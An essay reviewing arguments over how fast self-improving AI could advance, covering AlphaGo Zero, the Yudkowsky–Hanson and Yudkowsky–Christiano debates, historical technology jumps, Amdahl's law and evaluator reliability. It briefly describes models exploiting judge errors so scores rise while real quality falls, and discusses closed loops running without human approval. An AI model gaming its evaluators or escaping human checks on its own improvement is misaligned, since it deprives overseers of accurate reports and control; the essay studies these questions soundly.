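A 2026 essay, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons between people with years of experience and networks that start with none. It cites an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognize things like ladders and enemies. Players needed less than two minutes to finish the original game but more than twenty to finish the disguised version. The essay also argues that most ways of closing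 the gap would take more computing power than today's models use.

Byrnes replied that the driving example still works if both learners get the same experience, because no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The author accepted that some ideas were missing, but didn't expect them to be very different from current ones. The gap seems real, but smaller than it looks from the raw numbers.

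Language models could become very capable despite a gap in sample efficiency. Patel notes that a company can train a model once, however wastefully, and spread the cost over billions of uses. He describes the companies' plan as automating AI research first, then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. An inefficient process can find an efficient learner, as evolution did when it produced the brain, which answers one reader's objection that the plan is circular. The gap is evidence that much better learning methods exist, but it doesn't show who or what will find them.

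### AlphaGo Zero

The main precedent for a jump of this kind is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built to play the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by playing against themselves. One of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without the human games.

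AlphaGo Zero uses a single neural network. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations, using the network to choose which ones to explore and to judge where they lead. This search produces a new set of move probabilities, π, which are usually much better than the network's own. The program plays on in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

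(z − v)² − π·log p

plus a small term that discourages large weights. The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the winner, and the second as its move probabilities get closer to those from the search. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from. Every so often, a new version plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

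AlphaGo Zero trained in a closed loop, without human intervention, and each gain helped to produce the next. But it changed only its weights, and never altered the network design, the search or the training rule, which people had created.

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. Within 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A larger version, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had won 60–0 against top professionals online.

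The result against Master is more informative, because Master had the same kind of network and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time, AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Master had therefore already made more than three quarters of AlphaGo Zero's improvement over AlphaGo Lee while using human data. Much of that improvement probably came from better network design, since Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network each added about 600 points. AlphaGo Zero showed that human games were unnecessary, but dropping them wasn't the main source of its improvement.

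Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network only to predict experts' moves. This network played better at first and remained the better predictor of human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. An evaluator who tested both systems in the first few hours, or scored them on agreement with experts, would have picked the one that ended up weaker.

Go is unusually well suited to this kind of learning. The program had the rules, so it could simulate any sequence of moves exactly. It needed little besides computing time to play millions of games, and the rules determined who won each one. Few other activities have all these advantages. A company's strategy may take years to succeed or fail, nobody can replay it a million times, and people may disagree about whether it worked. Mathematics with a proof checker is much more like Go.

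### How Yudkowsky and Hanson read the result

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took AlphaGo Zero's results as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson over "foom", their word for a sudden rise in AI capability. As he understood it, Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialized components from many companies. But AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human knowledge of Go, and one laboratory had built it from a fairly simple design. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them. Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

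He accepted that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI and that Go was a closed system. But people had needed centuries to learn to play the same game well. If someone believed the wider world contained facts that even a very fast learner couldn't pick up quickly, he wanted them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger described recursive self-improvement as a cautious argument that AI could far exceed people. They thought AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, had shown that AI could do so even without recursive self-improvement. A commenter objected that this rewrote history, because Yudkowsky's institute had originally planned to build a seed AI, meaning an AI designed to improve itself.

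Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple tool that beats people at a narrow task, as sorting algorithms and linear regression already did. Most useful software combines many such tools, and the hard part is managing the combination. He had made a related point about an earlier AlphaGo in *How Different AGI Software* on Overcoming Bias, arguing that big single innovations are rare and that most of the value comes from many small ones. He thought finding another tool was hardly evidence that one final tool would be enough.

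Later events have supported parts of both views. Hanson's estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress now looks far too long. Language models gained a wide range of abilities from a fairly simple design, and Yudkowsky has said even he was surprised by how little complexity it took. He added that this made a long period of capable but not superintelligent AI more plausible. If Patel is right about expert data, much of the models' range comes from the piecemeal work that Hanson expected.

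### Whether a new method would arrive gradually

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Byrnes that a weaker version of any new method would come first. It would probably need far more computing power than the finished version, and developers would combine it with language models to get results sooner. He expected someone with a large cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a graphics card. The new method might then speed up the existing trend without breaking from it.

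Greenblatt also thought AlphaGo Zero's rise was less sudden than it looked. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best, while the total computing power used less than tripled. But the final version used a larger network and trained for much longer. He estimated that going from a skilled player to far above the best would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power if developers used the right network for each amount of computing power. Earlier Go and chess programs had taken many years to pass through the human range.

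Evolution provides another reason to expect gradual change. It works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm probably had to be useful when it appeared. Researchers might find a few of the parts, build a modest AI from them and then need years to find the others. One objection is that researchers may find the parts in a different order than evolution did. If an engineer copies a modern steam engine piece by piece, the copy may do nothing until the last piece is in place, even though the first steam engines worked and were much simpler.

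Byrnes doubted that imitation would help the new method. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. A system that learned by imitation would start saying the same thing in similar situations, and Byrnes thought this would get in the way of understanding. He also said that a mixed system no better than a language model wouldn't count against his claim, which is that little work separates the first system that can do more than language models from superintelligence. He compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo.

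Greenblatt answered that this comparison supports his own view. The older Go programs were already fairly strong, and AlphaGo came from a big company with a lot of computing power. Language models would likewise automate a good deal of human work before a well-funded project overtook them. Greenblatt's argument seems stronger, because developers could use language models to choose experiments or prepare lessons for a new system without making it copy anyone. But he gave a 10% chance that a sudden advance in methods would produce a jump worth at least two years of progress before AI could fully automate AI research. He gave about a 3% chance to a version close to Byrnes's, in which a small team makes the jump in under two weeks.

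### How long the wait might be

Byrnes guesses that the new method is 5 to 25 years away. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The transformer, the network design behind language models, was nine years old, so Alexander expects the next discovery of that size in about nine years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the same rule gives sixteen years for a discovery of that size. He puts the chance of another discovery the size of the transformer at 25% within three years, and the chance of one the size of deep learning at 25% within five.

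These figures follow from a simple formula. If the last such discovery was a years ago, the chance of going another t years without one is

a / (a + t)

The formula gives a 50% chance of waiting more than a years, a 75% chance of waiting more than a/3 (three years for a = 9 and a little over five for a = 16), and a 25% chance of waiting more than 3a (27 and 48 years). The range is so wide because each estimate uses only one date, and the dates depend on which discoveries count as big enough. Still, the result supports Alexander's main point that someone who thinks AI needs a new method has little reason to be confident that the method is decades away.

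Alexander also argues that extrapolating from language models may work even if they never reach human-level AI. The long trend in AI includes changes of method, such as deep learning, the transformer and, in 2024, models that reason at length before answering. In his account, new methods kept progress going when older ones stopped benefiting from more computing power. While language models still benefit, companies have little reason to take a risk on another method. When language models stall, the next method would therefore probably start from the level they had reached, and progress would continue at about the same rate.

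This assumes that the next change will be like the previous ones, but another of Alexander's points suggests it might not be. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and he thinks companies spent most of that time scaling up. Now that they have scaled up, a company could give a promising new method enormous computing power almost at once. If the method also made much better use of that power, as Byrnes expects, performance would rise well above the old trend.

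### Testing the argument on today's systems

If today's models are the wrong kind of system, their successes can't easily count against Byrnes's view, which makes it hard to test. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem with him in 2023, arguing that anyone who expects a sudden jump from a new kind of AI must also expect the present kind not to transform the world first. Language models were then earning about $1 billion a year, and Christiano thought each further increase should make the sudden jump seem less likely. Byrnes replied that a theory can be sound without predicting everything, just as the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. He thought it had always been obvious that ordinary AI could earn billions, given the size of the translation industry alone.

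Byrnes is right that a theory needn't predict everything, but Christiano's point still has some force, because a jump matters less if slower AI progress has already changed the world. Greenblatt later judged that the huge investment in AI was evidence for gradual change, with a strength of about two to one. Given that evidence, someone who was 50% confident in a sudden jump would drop to 33%, and someone who was 90% confident would drop to 82%.

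In a February 2026 interview, Byrnes said he should never have predicted that language models would "plateau", since even chess programs keep getting better at chess. He now says that language models will never match the brain in some respects. He admitted that he would probably have been surprised by how much they could already do, but he still thought they struggled more the further a task was from anything people had done before. This revised view is compatible with almost any rise in test scores.

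Byrnes does predict that a language model in a closed loop, where it kept thinking, trained on its own conclusions and built on them, would lock in its mistakes and eventually get worse. People, by contrast, built up mathematics over centuries without proof checkers.

A proof checker can catch a language model's mistakes, so Byrnes's prediction is more plausible in fields where nothing outside the system can do this. If a language model kept making discoveries in such a field for months, with nobody correcting it, that would be strong evidence against his prediction.

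## The argument that current progress is the best guide

Other researchers expect AI to keep following its current trends even after it takes over the work of improving itself. They agree that feedback will matter, but they think it has already begun, will grow gradually, and will be measurable as it grows. If they are right, someone who follows the trends closely can predict how well a self-improving AI will perform, although those trends may well curve upward.

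### Minds and cities

Hanson doubts that intelligence has a single secret to discover, and in a 2010 essay he compared minds to cities. The land around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, not counting the buildings. Most of that value comes from how the city brings people together, and the Earth has about 72,000 other squares of land roughly the same size. New York's layout mostly dates from the time of horses and typewriters, and nobody really understands why it works so well. Someone who discovered a deep theory of cities could apparently design a far better one and sell the land for trillions. Each improvement would also attract more people, which would make further improvements more valuable.

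Yet nobody worries about what Hanson calls a "city-ularity". Hanson thinks a city works well because people have got many details right, and no single insight could supply them all. Someone designing a city from scratch would have to know in advance which changes would help. The parts of a mind also depend on one another in complicated ways, so he thinks minds too improve best a little at a time.

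Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about a real example in 2008. In 1962, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to make tools that would help people make better tools. His team built a working hypertext system and in 1968 gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse. The team had a long head start and a plan for improving its own tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a competitor can turn its output back into better resources or a better design for itself. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team hadn't.

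The comparison with cities has a weakness. Nobody can make a thousand copies of New York, change the streets in each and keep the best one, but a program can do something like this with its own code. Yudkowsky has since stressed that people never had this ability with their brains. An AI that could test changes cheaply might get thousands of details right in a short time, so Hanson could be right that improvement depends on many details but wrong about how fast it would happen. But if testing a change takes a training run that costs millions of dollars, improving an AI is more like improving a city.

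### A mediocre self-improver comes first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He concluded that someone will build a slightly worse version of any extremely capable AI first, and that this version will already transform the world. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it.

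Christiano also used the argument to predict that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, world output now takes about 25 years to double. Under Christiano's prediction, annual growth would therefore rise from about 3% to about 19% before it reached 100%.

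Christiano explained his reasoning further in an online debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expected AI to take over from human researchers when it was roughly as fast as they were. If people could double an AI's abilities in a year, they would start relying on AI researchers that could also do it in about a year, rather than wait for one that could do it in ten seconds. Similarly, if some prototype could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier system could probably have done so in a month, and the explosion would have started with that system.

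For example, suppose human researchers produce one unit of progress a year, and AI adds an eighth of a unit at first but doubles its contribution every year. Total annual output then grows by 11% in the first year, and by 20%, 33%, 50% and 67% in the next four. AI's contribution matches that of the human researchers at the end of the third year, without a sudden jump in output. But someone who extrapolated the first year's 11% growth would predict an annual output of 1.9 units after five years, instead of the actual 5. A forecaster would do much better by measuring the AI's contribution separately and extrapolating that. Christiano's argument therefore supports extrapolation only if the measurements capture how much AI is contributing to research, which ordinary benchmark scores don't.

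Yudkowsky mainly replied that a feedback loop, like the one in Fermi's nuclear pile, can have a threshold. A mediocre self-improver may come before a great one, but perhaps only days before. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is almost no time on the scale of evolution.

How sudden a threshold looks depends on how long each round of the loop takes. With a k of 1.001, an improvement's effect grows by only 1% in ten rounds, but about 22,000-fold in 10,000. Those 10,000 rounds would take more than 800 years if each required a month of retraining, but less than three hours if a program could edit itself once a second. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore much stronger for a seed AI that rewrites itself while running than for a series of models that companies train one after another. With slow rounds, k would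 have to rise well above 1 to cause an explosion, and researchers would have time to notice it rising.

### Precursors and thresholds

Yudkowsky also argued that a system with 95% of another's technology need not have a large fraction of its effect. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain, but they can't build a rocket that goes a tenth of the way to the Moon.

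Christiano thought we could learn little about AI from chimpanzees, because evolution hadn't been selecting for the ability to build technology. An ability that isn't being selected for can change abruptly, while engineers will be trying to make AI useful all along. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano had explained away an example of a jump without giving any reason to expect smooth progress. He argued that natural selection had produced human intelligence by adding relatively few genes to an ape, so some small changes to a mind must produce many new abilities at once.

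Christiano's better reason for expecting smooth progress is competition. He argued that large leaps happen mostly in neglected fields, where easy improvements are still available. He thought Go programs had leapt ahead because a large laboratory had taken over from individual programmers, and that even this leap amounted to only a few years of progress. He expected companies to have spent enormous sums looking for improvements by the time AI can automate AI research, which would make it hard for a single project to pull far ahead. He accepted that a sudden rise in spending, from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a year, would move him towards Yudkowsky's view.

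This is a good reason to expect fewer surprises from methods that many companies are already trying to improve. It applies less well to a method they have ignored, such as the new kind of learning that Byrnes expects.

The two also disagreed about what happens when people leave the process. Christiano expected that by then people would be adding only modestly to the output, so removing them would make little difference. Yudkowsky didn't think people had dropped out of Go this way. Christiano seems right if people remain as optional helpers, but if every change has to wait for their approval, removing them could still speed things up suddenly.

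Christiano made an important exception for cases where people couldn't or wouldn't use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. He thought a sudden takeoff was very likely in such cases. The earlier trend would come from a period when people had deliberately kept AI from contributing to its own improvement, and the AI's unused abilities would then all take effect at once.

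### Computers have long helped to design computers

Another argument for extrapolation is that chip engineers have used computers to design new chips for decades, so the feedback isn't new. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 posts added that computers were doing more of the work with each generation. If so, extrapolations of Moore's Law already include the feedback. The commenter did expect the loop to run faster once people were no longer part of it.

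Hanson, who saw similar feedback loops in economic growth, said that nearly anything can look new or familiar depending on which features people emphasize. Yudkowsky answered that extrapolating from human progress to a self-modifying AI was like extrapolating from a bird's flight in air to flight outside the atmosphere.

The long history of computer-aided design shows that feedback needn't cause an explosion. But we can learn little about a strong feedback loop from a weak one. A loop gain of 0.05 makes each improvement worth about 5% more in the long run, and a gain of 0.1 makes it worth about 11% more. It would be hard to tell these values apart using historical data on chips, since a slightly larger research budget would have the same effect. Even an exact figure would apply only to a loop in which people chose the designs, as Yudkowsky argued with his example of engineers who run on their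 own chips.

It would be more useful to measure how k changes as machines take over more of the work. If progress stayed on trend while the machines' share rose from 10% to 50% and then to 90%, that would be some reason to expect the trend to continue, though not a conclusive one, because the last few per cent of the work may matter most.

### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looks at how often other technologies have broken their trends. The research group searched for inventions that might have caused a jump, chose measures such as building height or message speed, and collected historical data on them. It then compared each new record with what the earlier trend predicted.

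AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress. Suppose a trend has been rising by 2 units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in only 5 years, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump of at least 100 years "large", and called it "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new result to fall well outside it.

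The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were large. Only ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust:

| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
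| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

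At least one of these jumps appeared in 32% of the trends. This is more like an upper limit than an estimate for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even so, Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though not that common.

In the study, each trend had a large, robust jump about once every thousand years on average, which would make one in the next two decades very unlikely. But such jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the trends. If AI makes as much progress in twenty years as other technologies made in several centuries, the 14% figure is more relevant.

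Neither of the AI trends in the study had a jump of even ten years. The best chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, a neural network that became famous for recognizing images in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, although there were just two earlier years to compare it with. These results are evidence against jumps in AI, but measuring in years makes jumps hard to find in a fast-moving field. If a quantity doubles every year, a ten-year jump requires a result about a thousand times better than the trend predicted, so a sudden hundredfold improvement wouldn't count as one.

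Some of the jumps happened when smooth progress reached a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further over many years, but they couldn't beat ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then they were around four times as fast as the best liners. Grace notes that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the similar jump from missiles. Likewise, an evaluator who only records whether an AI can complete a whole research project alone might see a jump that they might have predicted by testing the separate skills.

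The *Great Eastern* shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of curve. The ship weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend. But the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Growth then fell far short of the curve. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and apparently nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. A forecaster who trusted the accelerating trend would have greatly overestimated the size of later ships.

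Grace also found that the rate of progress had changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, the old trend is a poor guide after a jump, because more fast progress is likely to follow.

### Gradual progress can still be fast

Progress can be continuous without being slow, as Ajeya Cotra explained in an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, written when GPT-4 was a leading model. Researchers were already handing small jobs to language models, and one of them put off coding for six hours while ChatGPT was down. Cotra therefore thought many accounts of an intelligence explosion were too all-or-nothing. In those accounts, people do all the research until they build a superintelligence, which then does years of research in days or weeks.

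As Cotra describes it, each generation of models takes over more of the research, which helps people build the next one sooner. By the time AI can do all of the research, progress may already be much faster than it is today. Cotra concluded that forecasters who imagine people doing all the research should expect milestones, such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to arrive sooner.

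The researcher Tom Davidson modelled this process and estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Someone who tested AI once a year would get only about three results during Davidson's transition.

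Progress could be even faster in Christiano's own scenario. He suggested that after AI had doubled the speed of the whole field, AI might double it again in six months, and then again in three. If the intervals kept halving, all later doublings would occur within a year of the first. The curve would resemble the one for Yudkowsky's chip engineers, but it would start from the pace of ordinary research, and people could watch the doublings get closer together.

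### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a way to test their views. Christiano expected coding assistants to start out poor, improve steadily, and make programming much faster before AI transformed the world. Yudkowsky didn't rule this out, but he expected regulation to keep even impressive AI from having much effect on the economy, so growth might look normal until the end. Christiano complained that a theory that predicted nothing unusual beforehand shouldn't get credit for surprises afterwards.

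Christiano and Yudkowsky also interpreted the same events differently. In a later exchange, they discussed reports about EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games. Yudkowsky thought the reports, if true, falsified Christiano's view of modern AI.

They did find one disagreement that later events would settle. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within its time limits. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

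Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported that a Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, solving five of the six problems and scoring 35 points out of 42. It worked in ordinary language and finished within the 4.5-hour limit, and the contest's coordinators graded its answers. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, enough for silver, but they had needed experts to translate the problems and two to three days of computation. OpenAI's model also scored 35 in 2025 (Willison, 2025), and both models failed to solve the sixth problem.

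Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but only slightly. He had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result doubles the odds in his favour. Someone who had thought the two equally reliable would now be 67% confident in Yudkowsky, while someone who had been 80% confident in Christiano would still favour Christiano, with 67% confidence. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by even less, a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1.

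Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he thought the forecast was a poor test of extrapolation, because Olympiad results showed almost no trend to extrapolate. Companies had also invested little in proving theorems, so his argument about crowded fields didn't apply. He believed most people working on deep learning would have given a figure above 16%, which they could have done without sharing Yudkowsky's views on self-improvement.

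The winning systems did not improve themselves. DeepMind's researchers had trained their model further on mathematical problems, given it a collection of good solutions, and added hints on how to approach Olympiad questions.

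## The argument that a closed loop will do worse than expected

A self-improving system would not have the kind of help that people gave the Olympiad models, so some researchers think today's scores overstate what a closed loop would achieve. They mostly accept that AI already speeds up AI research, but they expect each round of improvement to lose some of what the last one gained.

### Lossy self-improvement

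In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert lists three conditions for recursive self-improvement. The loop has to be closed, so that models keep producing better models. It has to amplify itself, so that each model brings a bigger improvement than the one before. And it has to keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert thinks friction will undermine all three. He expects AI to become central to its own development, but thinks that in hindsight progress will look more linear than exponential.

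He describes three kinds of friction, which don't match the conditions one to one. The first is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful to people. Developers also have to improve many abilities at once without damaging others. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in the last 1 to 3% of performance. If so, an agent that reached 97% of the best score might have done less than a tenth of the work. He remembers similar excitement during his PhD about AutoML, which tried to automate the design of neural networks but never changed his job.

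The second is that extra agents add less and less. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, and somebody has to direct them. Lambert thinks a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and some can use 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to have the same problem. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) also doubts that running many agents in parallel will greatly increase what AI can do.

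The third is that people decide who gets computing power. Many of the early gains came from small optimizations that cost less than $1 million a day, and Lambert doubts that companies would let AI spend billions without supervision. He considers this a minor friction. Companies could also change their minds, and progress could then speed up suddenly, as Christiano warned.

Since Lambert wrote in March 2026, AI has taken over more of the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. This is some evidence against Lambert's view that supervision will hold agents back. But it measures how much work AI does, so it doesn't test his main prediction, which is that more work will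 bring less and less improvement.

### Practice that only the real world provides

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may take over AI research completely, but doubts that such a system, working inside a data centre, would soon learn to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He thinks an isolated system would keep improving on its own tests while gaining much less ability outside them.

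He starts from the view that AI gets good at what it has a chance to practise. This would explain why a model could outscore law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. Companies build much of the practice material one piece at a time. At Mechanize, which makes training environments, an engineer typically spends a week on an environment that corrects a single weakness in a leading model.

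Reed thinks the material for practice doesn't exist for most kinds of work. Programmers have left huge numbers of programs, but most other professions have left descriptions and advice. Learning from these is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Better sample efficiency, which Patel and Byrnes consider very important, would not solve this, because even an excellent learner can't learn from data that nobody has collected.

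Reed gives two reasons why simulations wouldn't solve the problem either. First, a system can't tell whether a simulation has made it better at a job unless it can measure success at the real job. Second, some of the information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until a company offers it to them. He concludes that most skills will have to come from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

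Even if Reed is right, performance could still rise sharply in programming, mathematics and AI research. Chan and colleagues note that agents can quickly test changes to AI software and see which ones speed up their own progress, while fields such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback. High scores in programming, mathematics and AI research would then be weak evidence of how well a self-improving system would perform in fields like biology.

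An obvious objection is that a system might learn how to learn in the data centre, then learn everything else on the job. Reed replies that nobody could tell a good learning method from a bad one without testing it on a wide range of real problems. This seems to be the weakest part of his argument. Human brains are good at learning chemistry and aircraft design, though they evolved before either existed. A company could also test a new method on games and programming languages that the system had never seen. Reed's point about speed is stronger, since even a very fast learner would have to wait for results that take months or years to arrive.

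### How reliable the evaluator is

Reed's argument depends on what a system can use to check its own progress. Chen and colleagues, who found that self-improvement goes furthest where the evaluator is most reliable, rank the possible evaluators in four levels:

| Evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Proof checkers and other formal verifiers | They cover only questions that someone can state formally |
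| Running a program or a set of tests | A program can pass every test and still be wrong |
| Another model's judgement | The judge can be wrong, and training can exploit its errors |
| The system's own confidence | The system can be confident and wrong |

The evaluators near the bottom are less reliable but cover more kinds of work. A system with a proof checker can keep going indefinitely without accepting a false proof, but very little of what people want from AI comes as a formal proof. A model can judge almost anything, and its verdicts match people's about 80% of the time. But models tend to give higher scores to long answers and to their own work, and the order of the answers can affect the verdict. If a system is trained hard enough to raise these scores, the real quality of its work eventually falls.

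Chen and colleagues describe four ways a self-improvement loop can fail. In a *self-confirming loop*, the system that produces the answers also judges them, so the same biases affect the answers and the judgments. In one experiment, rewards based on a model's confidence mainly reinforced the mistakes the model was most confident in.

A system *collapses* when repeated training on its own output makes that output degenerate, with the rarer kinds of example disappearing first. Researchers disagree about how serious this is, because they can often prevent it by controlling what goes into the training data and tying rewards to something outside the model. Chen and colleagues conclude that a loop with no outside information will get worse, but that no practical system has to work this way. Nobody knows how little outside information is enough. A loop without people can still get information from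 compilers, experiments or, as AlphaGo Zero did, the rules of a game.

*Diversity collapse* affects systems that set their own problems. The part that invents problems ends up producing only the few kinds that earn rewards, and the part that solves them runs out of new things to learn.

In *frame lock-in*, the system keeps making real progress on a question that is no longer worth answering. Unlike the other three failures, it doesn't show up in numbers that the system already tracks, such as how varied its output is, so test scores could keep rising while the work became less useful. Records of earlier attempts can make frame lock-in worse. In one study, agents that could read about past failures progressed faster, but the records sometimes kept capable agents from trying a different approach.

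There is some evidence that AI can notice when an evaluator has gone wrong. The autonomous system that ran a model's post-training for several weeks found partway through that its internal score was reaching record highs while its results on an external test weren't improving. It began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign, and finished eighth out of about 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard. But the system could discover the problem only because people had given it an external test to compare against.

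In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026), the computer scientist Zitong Yang calls verification "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems". People still choose which part of the code AI should improve, and AI still judges its own results poorly. Yang said that if a system can't tell whether its last change helped, the loop may stop after one round. Jeff Clune, who co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, told Schlak that solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refining. But he put the chance of a self-improving AI at only 10% within two years and 50% within five.

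### The work that people still do

If people have to check the results or choose the questions, their work limits how much AI can speed up the rest. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows by how much. If AI does a share f of the work s times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With s = 100, the formula gives speedups of about 9 times at f = 0.9, 50 at f = 0.99 and 100 at f = 1, as in the earlier example. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. If AI can do 90% of the work, it finishes its part in 0.9 days, but people still need 10 days for the rest.

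Sceptics can point out that at 90%, people account for 10 of the 10.9 days. Making the AI infinitely fast would save less than a day, so an AI that improved itself would hardly speed up its own development. If the AI became 1% faster, the project would go only about 0.08% faster.

But by the same formula, automating the last steps could make a large difference. At 99% automation, a 1% faster AI makes the project about 0.5% faster, and at 100% it makes the project 1% faster. The feedback is about twelve times stronger at 100% than at 90%. Someone who measured the loop at 90% could correctly conclude that the feedback was very weak and still badly underestimate how strong it would be once the loop closed.

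Which of these applies depends on whether AI can do the last steps at all, and how well. Developers will probably automate the easiest work first, so the remaining 10% may be harder. AI might do it only slightly faster than people, or badly. However, the formula assumes that research always needs the same mix of tasks, and researchers can often work around a slow one. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow progress.

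### Computing power and time for experiments

Automating every task people do might still not be enough, because research also needs computers to run experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of them. But these AI researchers would have to share the chips with their experiments.

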